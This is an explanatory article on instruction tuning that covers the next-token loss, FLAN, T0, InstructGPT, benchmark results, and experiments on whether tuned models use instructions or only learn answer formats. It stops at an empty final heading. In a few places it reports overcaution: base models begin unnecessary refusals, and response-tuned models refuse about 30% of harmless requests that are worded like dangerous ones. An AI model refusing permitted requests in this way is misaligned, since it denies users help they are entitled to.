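# Next-Token Prediction as the Training Objective for Instruction Following: Its Limits and the Proposed Alternatives

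## What is a language model trained to do when it is tuned on instructions?

Instruction tuning is a stage in building an AI assistant. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text, collect requests paired with good responses, and adjust the model until those responses become probable. The method is inexpensive by the standards of the field, and nearly every assistant goes through it. Critics object that the training score measures how probable the model makes the particular words of an example response, and only indirectly whether the model has done what the request said.

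A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that had already been trained to predict the next token on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. This first and by far largest round of training is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is called a base model.

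### Why a base model continues a request

Nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction because questions on the web often appear in lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training stages, also describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it.

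Even so, a base model often already has the relevant knowledge. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It immediately gave the right name, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained to be an assistant, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

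Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case with the company's GPT-3 model in the Axios article *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, he said, GPT-3 might set out theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts the pattern of "text on a random webpage".

### The loss

Instruction tuning keeps next-token prediction and changes the text. Each training example has an instruction $I$, usually some input $x$ for the instruction to work on, and a reference response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training lowers the next-token loss:

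$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before position $t$. At each position, the formula converts the probability the model gave the reference token into a penalty, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. This penalty is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and training a model to lower it is called "maximum likelihood" training.

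Wei and colleagues used an example that serves for a calculation: "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" Treat the reference response, "Le chien court", as three tokens, and suppose that the model gives them these probabilities:

| What the model receives | Reference token | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Le | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| The request, then "Le" | chien | 0.8 | 0.223 |
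| The request, then "Le chien" | court | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The penalties add up to 1.022, so the loss is 1.022 / 3, or about 0.341. The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and its negative logarithm is also 1.022. Lowering the loss on this example therefore means making this one response more probable. The training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of examples.

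In the last row, the model receives "Le chien" from the reference response, even if its own sample at the second position would have been "chat". This procedure, called teacher forcing, lets the software compute every position of a response in one pass, because the model doesn't have to generate the earlier tokens first. Once the model is in use, there is no reference response, and it predicts each new token from the ones it has already written.

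In the last row, "Le chien est en train de courir" would also translate the sentence. But after "Le chien", the loss penalizes probability given to "est" exactly as much as probability given to "mange" ("eats"), which would make the translation wrong. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference token at each position, so it doesn't measure whether some other response would have satisfied the request.

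The sum includes only the response's tokens. In practice, the software joins the request and response into a single sequence and multiplies each token's penalty by a mask of 1 or 0. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes a research agent, sets this mask to 1 for the assistant's tokens and to 0 for the instruction and for text returned by tools. The model still predicts every response token from the instruction, but incurs no penalty for failing to predict the instruction itself. Lambert's reason for leaving the instruction out is that the model should learn to produce responses and doesn't need to predict what users will type. In a conversation with several turns, developers count either all of the assistant's turns or only the last. A variant that *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) calls instruction modelling puts the instruction's tokens back into the loss.

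Lambert notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining, apart from the mask. Tuning differs mostly in its data and learning rate. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in tuning. They also had to choose a format, which uses special tokens to mark where each user or assistant turn begins and ends. Because the end marker is part of the response, the model also learns when to stop.

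### How instruction tuning began

Wei and colleagues at Google named the method "instruction tuning" in 2021. They took 62 existing datasets for language tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture to produce FLAN. To test whether FLAN could follow instructions for a kind of task it had not been tuned on, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster under test out of the tuning. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received worked examples in the prompt.

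It gained little where the task was already a matter of finishing a sentence, and outdid its own base model on only three of seven such tasks. Below a certain size the tuning did harm: models of 8 billion parameters and fewer got worse at unseen tasks. (Developers now tune models of that size as a matter of course, on far more examples.)

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. They tuned one version of the model on inputs and outputs alone, and another with only the task and dataset name before each input. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model tuned with instructions. The instruction text is therefore important in training, but this is weaker evidence that the tuned model understands what an instruction means, because the version tuned on inputs and outputs alone saw no instructions until the test.

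A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Thirty-six contributors wrote prompts for the project in whatever style they liked. T0 is about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types left out of T0's training. One part of T0 processes the input and another generates the output, so the model is "never trained to generate the input" and needs no mask. The team took no position on why prompts help. The leading explanation was that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but other researchers had already disputed how much a prompt's meaning contributes.

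FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which the company announced in January 2022, learned from requests that people had sent to its models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote model responses, and the team tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with the next-token loss.
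2. The contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings.
3. On a further 31,000 prompts, the team used that second model's scores to train the first by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model writes answers and high-scoring answers become more likely.

The contractors preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's output 85% of the time.

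A comparison in the paper only partly shows how much of this the first step achieved. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Against their own first-step model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%, while the finished InstructGPT won 73.4%. The later steps therefore added a good deal. But the two losing versions and the first-step model all learned from example responses, so the gap between them suggests that the examples made the difference. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) draws that conclusion, saying that academic tasks do not fully represent what customers ask for.

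### The complaint

Ouyang and colleagues called the language modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", a criticism others have since repeated. They were referring to pretraining. The first step of their own method used the same loss on better text, and their criticism leaves open whether the loss is still at fault when every example is a request with a good response.

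Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) extend the complaint to instruction tuning in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*. In Section 8.5, "Learning to Follow Instruction rather than Merely Generating Y", they write that the goal is a model that follows instructions, but the training objective is still the likelihood of reference outputs. A model can therefore learn to generate the output Y from the input X without understanding the instruction I. Suppose that every film review in the training data comes with a request to label its sentiment. A model could then ignore the request, predict the label from the review alone, and have just as low a loss.

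Lou and colleagues call for a new objective that teaches instruction following explicitly, which they hope would also reduce the need for large sets of labelled examples. They offer no experiment to support the claim and no formula for the new objective. The loss permits what they describe, but how often it happens also depends on the data. For some datasets, Wei and colleagues included templates that reversed the task, so that a set of film reviews also produced requests to write a review. In those cases, the right kind of output depended on the text of the request.

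### Where it sits in a 2026 training pipeline

Instruction tuning is one form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on the tokens of example responses. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual stages after pretraining as SFT, preference optimisation and RL. Preference optimisation, most often done with DPO, trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse.

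*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, was trained on about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL. Two other AI models generated the SFT responses. InstructGPT used far fewer prompts for SFT, 13,000, and contractors wrote the responses.

The order of the training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, whose developers put RL before DPO, and an experimental line of Olmo 3 that skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to RL. By Lambert's account, the recipe for DeepSeek R1 uses SFT twice, and the second round trains on about 800,000 examples drawn largely from the model's own output after RL. Some newer recipes train separate specialists after a shared round of SFT and then merge their skills into one model.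 Because a finished assistant has usually been trained on several objectives, its failures or successes cannot be attributed to the next-token loss alone. The cleanest evidence of that loss's effects comes from models whose training stopped after SFT.

### Three tests

Much of that evidence comes from three benchmarks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests whether models obey verifiable constraints, those a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It has 541 prompts covering 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests 58 verifiable constraints that are not in IFEval, across 300 prompts. AlpacaEval is a looser measure that uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses to 805 everyday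 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins.

AlpacaEval's judge is biased toward longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's score from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. Their statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

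Pyatkin and colleagues ran all three tests on Tülu 3 8B after each stage of its training:

| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

Most of the IFEval score is in place after SFT, while preference optimisation nearly triples the AlpacaEval score. The IFBench score stays under 30 throughout. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between IFEval and IFBench as a sign that models overfit to IFEval's 25 familiar constraints. Some of the gap must also be due to difficulty, since they chose IFBench's new constraints to be challenging. For example, one requires two declarative sentences for every question.

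## How can a model match the example responses without following the instructions?

Lou and colleagues warned that a model might ignore the instruction. Information theory lets us calculate exactly how much this would raise the model's training loss, and for some datasets the increase is zero.

### When ignoring the instruction costs nothing

For this calculation, take the penalty for a whole response, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)$, without dividing by the number of tokens. Averaged over everything the data source could produce, the penalty has a floor, the entropy $H(y \mid I, x)$. This measures how unpredictable the response remains to someone who knows the instruction and the input. An instruction-blind model, whose answer depends on the input but not on what the instruction asks, has a floor of $H(y \mid x)$. The gap between the two floors is the mutual information between response and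 instruction, given the input:

$$\mathrm{MI}(y; I \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid I, x) \le H(I \mid x)$$

Reading the instruction can lower the best achievable loss by at most the entropy of the instruction given the input, so the reduction is small whenever the input makes the instruction easy to predict.

Suppose that a dataset consists of film reviews, and that each review comes equally often with two requests. One asks for the sentiment, and the answer is "negative". The other asks for the genre, and the answer is "horror". A model that reads the request can give the right answer a probability of 1, for a penalty of 0. A blind model can do no better than 0.5 for each answer, for a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the dataset contains only the sentiment request, both models can reach 0. The same formula covers other cases:

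| What each input comes with | Cost of ignoring the instruction, in nats per example |
|---|---|
| One instruction | 0 |
| Ten rewordings of one instruction | 0 |
| Two instructions with different answers, 95% and 5% of the time | 0.199 |
| Two instructions with different answers, equally often | 0.693 |
| 46 instructions with different answers, equally often | 3.829 |

With the 95–5 split, a blind model that always outputs its most probable answer is right 95% of the time. The FLAN templates that only rephrase a request don't change the mutual information, which rises only when different instructions for the same input require different answers.

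Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the MUFFIN dataset on this principle, with an average of 46 instructions for each of its 1,463 inputs. They also converted some tasks to multiple choice and shuffled the options, so that a model can't predict the correct letter without using the options. The last row of the table gives an upper bound for such data, since some instructions will share an answer.

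Many tuning examples, such as a request to name the highest mountain in the world, have no separate input. A model that ignored the whole request would have nothing to work from and would incur a large penalty, but it may still be able to ignore part of a request. If every request for a recipe in the data also asks for numbered steps, a model can learn that recipes have numbered steps and ignore the words that ask for them without increasing its penalty.

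These calculations show that on certain data a model that ignores the instructions can do as well as any other, but whether training produces such a model is an empirical question. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) described the problem before instruction tuning existed. It studied meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. If the model can infer the task from the test input alone, it can ignore the examples. The paper defines complete memorization as zero mutual information between the model's prediction and those examples, given the input.

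Yin and colleagues describe a model that judges how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. With few training objects, the model can memorize each one's standard position, but it then can't handle a new object. Two widely used methods often memorized in this way, and in some cases they performed near chance on new tasks. The usual remedy is to make the tasks "mutually exclusive", so that no single rule solves them all, for example by renumbering the image classes at random for each task. Yin and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, since prescriptions, for example, can't be assigned to symptoms at random.

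More recent evidence comes from robot control, where a model receives a camera image and a written command and outputs movements. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived the bound above for this setting in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. A recorded demonstration has many camera frames but only one command, so the command can be inferred from most frames. If the entropy of the command given the image is at most ε, the best model that ignores the command has a loss at most ε higher than the best model overall. Xu and colleagues also conclude that training produces the model that ignores the command because it is simpler, but this is a hypothesis, since the bound shows only that such a model would be nearly as good.

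In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with the commands removed and compared it with a normally trained version on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Each scene has only one task in three of LIBERO's four suites, but the Goal suite uses the same scene of bowls, a stove and a drawer for several tasks.

| LIBERO suite | Success with commands (%) | Success without commands (%) |
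|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports almost the same drop on the Goal suite for another model, from 95.8% to 9.2%. Picking one of the suite's ten tasks at random would give about 10%.

These blind models succeeded without receiving any commands in training, so the commands were not needed, but a model that does receive them might still learn to use them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test of this in which models trained on readable instructions were given unreadable ones. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed every Object task and 82–86% of Spatial tasks, but only 10% of Goal tasks. A second model, π0.5, fell to 62–72% where OpenVLA-OFT kept 97–100%.

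Lian and colleagues argue that when the mutual information is zero, so that the command adds nothing to what the image shows, a model can't learn to depend on the command. The π0.5 result suggests that this claim is too strong, because the model's success depended on the text even where the text added no information. The data determine whether a model can match the example responses while ignoring its instructions, and the rest of the training recipe affects whether it does ignore them.

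### How an average hides a failure

Even when the data do penalize a model for ignoring an instruction, the penalty may be almost invisible in the average loss. Suppose that a request asks for a letter with no greeting and the reference response is 300 tokens long. The first token decides whether the model obeys. If the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.5 and "Dear" the other 0.5, it will disobey in half of its letters. Compared with a model that gets this token right with certainty, its average loss is higher by

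$$\frac{-\ln 0.5}{300} = \frac{0.693}{300} \approx 0.0023$$

If the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.01, and so writes "Dear" nearly every time, the difference is still only 0.015. The model could make up for the smaller difference by raising the probability of each of the other 299 tokens by about a quarter of one percent, for instance from 0.7000 to 0.7016. A developer comparing two training runs by their average loss would probably not notice either difference.

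How developers average the loss also affects how much each response counts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the conventional loss that divides by the number of response tokens in the whole dataset. If a batch averaged this way contains only the 300-token letter and a one-token sentiment label, the label gets 1/301 of the weight, although it is the entire answer to its request. Averaging within each response first would give the label half the weight.

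A small contribution to the average doesn't mean that training ignores the token, however. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the standard formula for how the penalty at one position changes with the model's raw score $z_k$ for token $k$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for the token, and $Q_k$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other. The result is −0.5 for a reference token at probability 0.5 and −0.01 for one at 0.99. Training therefore pushes fifty times as hard on the score of the uncertain token as on that of the confident one. The averaging argument is mainly a reason to be wary of using the loss to measure how well a model follows instructions, and is weaker evidence about what a model can learn. What the model learns also depends on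 the data. If the only letters without greetings are complaints, the model can reduce the penalty by learning that complaints have no greeting.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about small differences in loss, using the case of in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They consider an idealized source of text for which earlier work had proved that a perfect model has this ability. For any gap in expected loss, however small, they construct a second model that is within that gap of the perfect one but gives the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts of this kind. Such prompts are so rare in the source that errors on them hardly affect the average loss. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training would find one.

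Lian and colleagues observed something similar in practice. On two large collections of robot recordings, their command-blind model reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model. This loss measures errors in predicted movements, so it isn't in nats. In a simulator that looked different from the training scenes, the blind model's success rate was close to zero, while a standard model's was 55.2%. They call the two losses comparable, although the blind model's is more than 50% higher. Even so, few people would guess from the losses that the blind model almost always fails in the simulator.

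### One reference response for each request

As the French translation showed, the loss penalizes harmless and harmful departures from the reference response alike. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) likewise point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym. Xie and colleagues add that the reference token is rarely the only valid continuation.

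A calculation shows how this can favor the wrong model. Suppose the request is to describe a film without using commas, and the reference response is "The film is slow but the ending is worth the wait.", which is 12 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. One model never uses a comma but can phrase the description in many ways, so it gives each reference token a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among equally good words. Another model has almost memorized the sentence and gives 11 of the tokens a probability of 0.95, but after "slow" it gives a comma a probability of 0.95 and "but" only 0.05.

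| Model | Penalties | Average loss | Uses a comma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient, varied wording | 12 × 0.693 | 0.693 | Never |
| Near-copy of the reference | 11 × 0.051 + 2.996 | 0.297 | Usually |

The model that breaks the rule has less than half the loss of the one that follows it. Its one large penalty falls on the comma, but the penalty would have been just as large if the model had preferred "yet" to "but", which breaks no rule. From this example alone, the model can't learn that the comma matters and the conjunction doesn't. The numbers are invented, and they prove only that the loss can rank two models in the wrong order. How often this happens would have to be measured on real responses.

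An obvious repair is to accept several tokens at each position. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict any noun from a set of interchangeable ones, such as "mom" and "mother". They built the sets with a dictionary database or another language model. But which substitutions are acceptable depends on the instruction, and a fixed list of synonyms doesn't account for it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the alternatives for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie". Either substitution may be harmless in a sentence about dessert, but it is a failure in a reply to someone who asked for a cake recipe.

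### What the lowest possible loss leaves open

Defenders of the next-token loss have a good reply to much of this. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of responses in the data source, the expected penalty for a model splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid I, x)\right] = H(y \mid I, x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta\right)\right]$$

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Another textbook result is that this divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree on every request the source produces. So with unlimited and varied data, the loss is lowest when the model matches the true distribution.

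In the film example, other people's responses to the same request would sometimes contain "yet" but never a comma, and the best model would learn both facts. It would never start the letter with "Dear". If the source gave each input several instructions that called for different answers, the best model would have to use the instructions.

Real tuning doesn't meet these conditions. A typical dataset has one response for each prompt, and developers often train on it several times. Chatterjee and colleagues, for instance, made five passes over LIMA, which has about 1,000 examples. On such a fixed set, a model reaches the lowest training loss by memorizing every reference response, giving each a probability of 1. Whether the model also learns the range of good responses depends on how it generalizes from similar prompts.

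A model that matches the true distribution also reproduces the mistakes in the data. If 5% of the responses break the word limit in their instructions, and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones, the model that best fits the data breaks the limit 5% of the time. Mistakes can be common. Two graduate students checked 200 examples from MUFFIN and judged that 27.5% lacked at least one of a valid task, a matching input and a correct output.

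The most important gap would remain even with unlimited data, because the expected loss covers only requests that the source can produce and doesn't constrain the model's answers to any others. Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language that has two rules. Each sequence must contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and an a can never follow a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model could still complete it in a way that obeys the first.

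Reizinger and colleagues trained a small model on this language with the next-token loss and gave it rule-breaking prompts of eight letters. It matched the numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, on average over 20 training runs. Two other models, which received additional helpful or misleading training, reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on these prompts. They attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of the model's design and training procedure to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

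The result concerns an artificial language with two symbols, but the same reasoning applies to instructions. Suppose every training prompt asks for a review's sentiment as "positive" or "negative", and a user then asks for "A" if the review is negative and "B" if it is positive. Two models could have exactly the same loss on the training distribution, yet one might follow the new rule while the other keeps answering "positive" or "negative". Researchers test for this by changing a rule in the prompt after training. A separate concern, about teacher forcing, is that a model trained only on reference text may make further errors after its own mistakes, even when the instructions are familiar.

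Something other than the tuning loss must determine how a model responds to an unfamiliar request, and the base model is an obvious candidate. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which models were tuned on responses without instructions. This training can directly teach a model only which responses are likely in general, yet the tuned models still followed instructions.

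## Do tuned models use the instruction, or only learn what answers look like?

If a model can follow instructions after training on responses alone, the instructions in the tuning data may contribute less than developers assume. Two sets of experiments, from 2023 and 2024, tested this. One removed most of the instructions' meaning, and the other left the instructions out altogether. In both, the models did nearly as well as normally tuned ones, but the researchers explained this differently.

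### Instructions without their meaning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 language model on Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 800 English tasks. Each prompt had a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and the input to process. Kung and Peng tested the model on tasks that were not in the training data.

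For classification tasks, Kung and Peng cut the definition down to the list of permitted answers. One definition asked which of two sentences would make a short story incoherent, and the stripped version read only "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested on stripped definitions scored about the same as models trained and tested on the originals, with anywhere from 10 to 800 training examples per task. Two larger models gave similar results:

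| Model and measure | Full definitions | Stripped definitions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, classification (% exactly right) | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, free text (overlap with reference wording) | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| T0 3B, overall score on T0's own tasks | 61.9 | 60.7 |

In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but trained the model with a worked example that had the right form and the wrong answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, this did almost no harm. At 200, the model trained with correct worked examples did slightly better.

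These results don't show that the models ignored their prompts, because each experiment left another way to identify the task. The stripped definitions came with two correct worked examples, and the wrong examples came with a full definition. The models used the worked examples at test time. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, scores fell, most on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle".

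Kung and Peng also used the same kind of definition in training and testing, which may be why they found so little harm. Wei and colleagues did not do this in their test of FLAN without instructions.

### How far guessing can go

Before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. Training on one example per task raised this to 97%, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%, so almost all of the early gain could have come from learning the form of the answer. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training did teach the model more than this form.

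A model can also score below its ability because its answers have the wrong form. On the same classification tasks, T0 scored 34.0%, worse than guessing, because about 35% of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%.

They also reported a result that points the other way, using Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied requests. When they removed the definitions from its test prompts without training it further, leaving one worked example, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. Alpaca must have been using the definitions, at least for free text. The LLaMA model in the table lost only three points because it had trained without the definitions and could learn to rely on the worked example instead.

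Kung and Peng concluded that much of tuned models' improvement may come from learning "superficial patterns" such as the output format. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledged that pretrained models might already understand instructions to some extent, a possibility they did not study.

The closest recent repeat comes from Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples, after damaging some or all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The results for Llama-3.1 8B on three standard tests with intact prompts were:

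| Tuning | MMLU (knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (school math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Intact instructions | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

Damaging the instructions did not hurt performance, but this is weak evidence about whether tuned models use them. The untuned model in the first row does about as well as the tuned ones, so these tests barely measure what tuning adds. The damage was also mild. One shuffled instruction began "Rewrite shorter given paragraph", and most people could still follow it.

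### Responses without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues at Stanford replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 examples with an empty string and tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses alone, a method they call response tuning. They also tuned the same base model on the full instruction-response pairs, then compared the two models' answers to the AlpacaEval requests. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The untuned base model won 2.4% against the same instruction-tuned model.

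Hewitt and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for this result. The tags that separate the user's turn from the assistant's might have indicated the task, but with meaningless tags the win rate was still 41.8%. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could indirectly teach the model the link between instructions and responses. They had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 such responses they found, and the result hardly changed. Llama-2's pretraining data might have included instruction examples, so they repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got a win rate of 43.7%.

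They then trained on responses that would be bad answers to most requests. Each of these models learned a single task, such as writing a poem for a given title, and faced the same general requests as before:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B (%) | Win rate, OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
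| Python code | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only on poems could answer a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The math model did the same, though most of its answers ended with four hash signs and a number, the format its training data used for final results. The chess model, however, wrote almost nothing but chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games start with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very predictable. Another possible reason is that the chess inputs were pairs of player ratings, while the inputs for the other tasks read as requests or questions.

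Their last experiment involved no training. They wrote a set of rules by hand that give each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w)$, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}$$

There were three rules:

1. The score of the end marker rises steadily with the length of the response. At 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the marker's probability by about 400 before rescaling.
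2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I" gets −5, for example, because the base model often used it to start an unnecessary refusal.
3. Every token already used gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to about 22% of what it was, again before rescaling.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned counterpart. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules don't depend on what a request means, so the ability to give relevant answers came from the base model. The model with these rules still performed far worse than the instruction-tuned one.

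### Two readings

These experiments could mean that tuning teaches the model only what good answers look like, and the model then produces something that fits that format. They could instead mean that the model already learned the link between instruction and response in pretraining, and tuning gets the model to use it. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, suggest that models could learn this link from web pages such as the question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange.

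Either reading explains why changing the instructions in the training data makes so little difference, but they imply different behavior after tuning. If the model has learned only a format, its answers should change little when the instruction changes, and response tuning should produce fluent answers that have little to do with the request. If the model learned to connect instructions with answers during pretraining, response tuning should produce answers that fit the request, even though the tuning data contained no instructions.

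The second reading fits the evidence better. A model can score decently by guessing when only a few labels are permitted, but it can't produce a plan for a trip to Paris that way. Alpaca's drop in performance without definitions is also consistent with this reading. The single-task results are stronger evidence, because those models gave general answers without being tuned on examples of them. This suggests that even the format of a good answer comes partly from pretraining.

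Hewitt and colleagues also tested the link in base models directly. They took two random instruction–response pairs and checked whether the model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the other response. A model that ignored the instruction would be right half the time on average. The scores were:

| Model | Before tuning (%) | After instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
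| Llama-2-7B | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5 | 74.3 |

Tuning didn't improve how well the model matches responses to instructions. The base model already gives the right response a higher probability than the wrong one, but it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response, such as a list of similar questions. Raising the probability of responses in general is therefore enough to make the right one the most probable. However, the test is easy, because a model can tell a tiramisu recipe from a Python function by topic alone. The test doesn't measure whether the model gives a higher probability to a recipe without eggs when the request rules them out.

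An and colleagues ran a harder test using refusals. They added 500 refusals of dangerous requests to 1,000 ordinary responses and trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on the responses alone. A model that learned only the proportion of refusals would refuse about a third of all requests, regardless of their content. This one refused 88% of dangerous requests, close to the 92% for a model trained on requests paired with responses. It also refused 32% of harmless requests worded to resemble dangerous ones, against 28% for the other model. It therefore distinguished fairly well between requests to refuse and requests to answer, although its tuning data contained no requests.

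This finding needs qualifying, because the response-tuned model already refused 42% of dangerous requests without any added refusals. The refusals also mention what they are refusing, such as violence toward animals, so the responses themselves tie refusal to certain topics. The smaller Gemma-2-2B refused only 45% of the time after response tuning, against 90% after tuning on instruction-response pairs. We would expect this under the second reading if smaller models learn a weaker link in pretraining. A weaker link may also explain why Kung and Peng's 770-million-parameter model did little better than guessing after its first few examples.

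### How much does pretraining supply?

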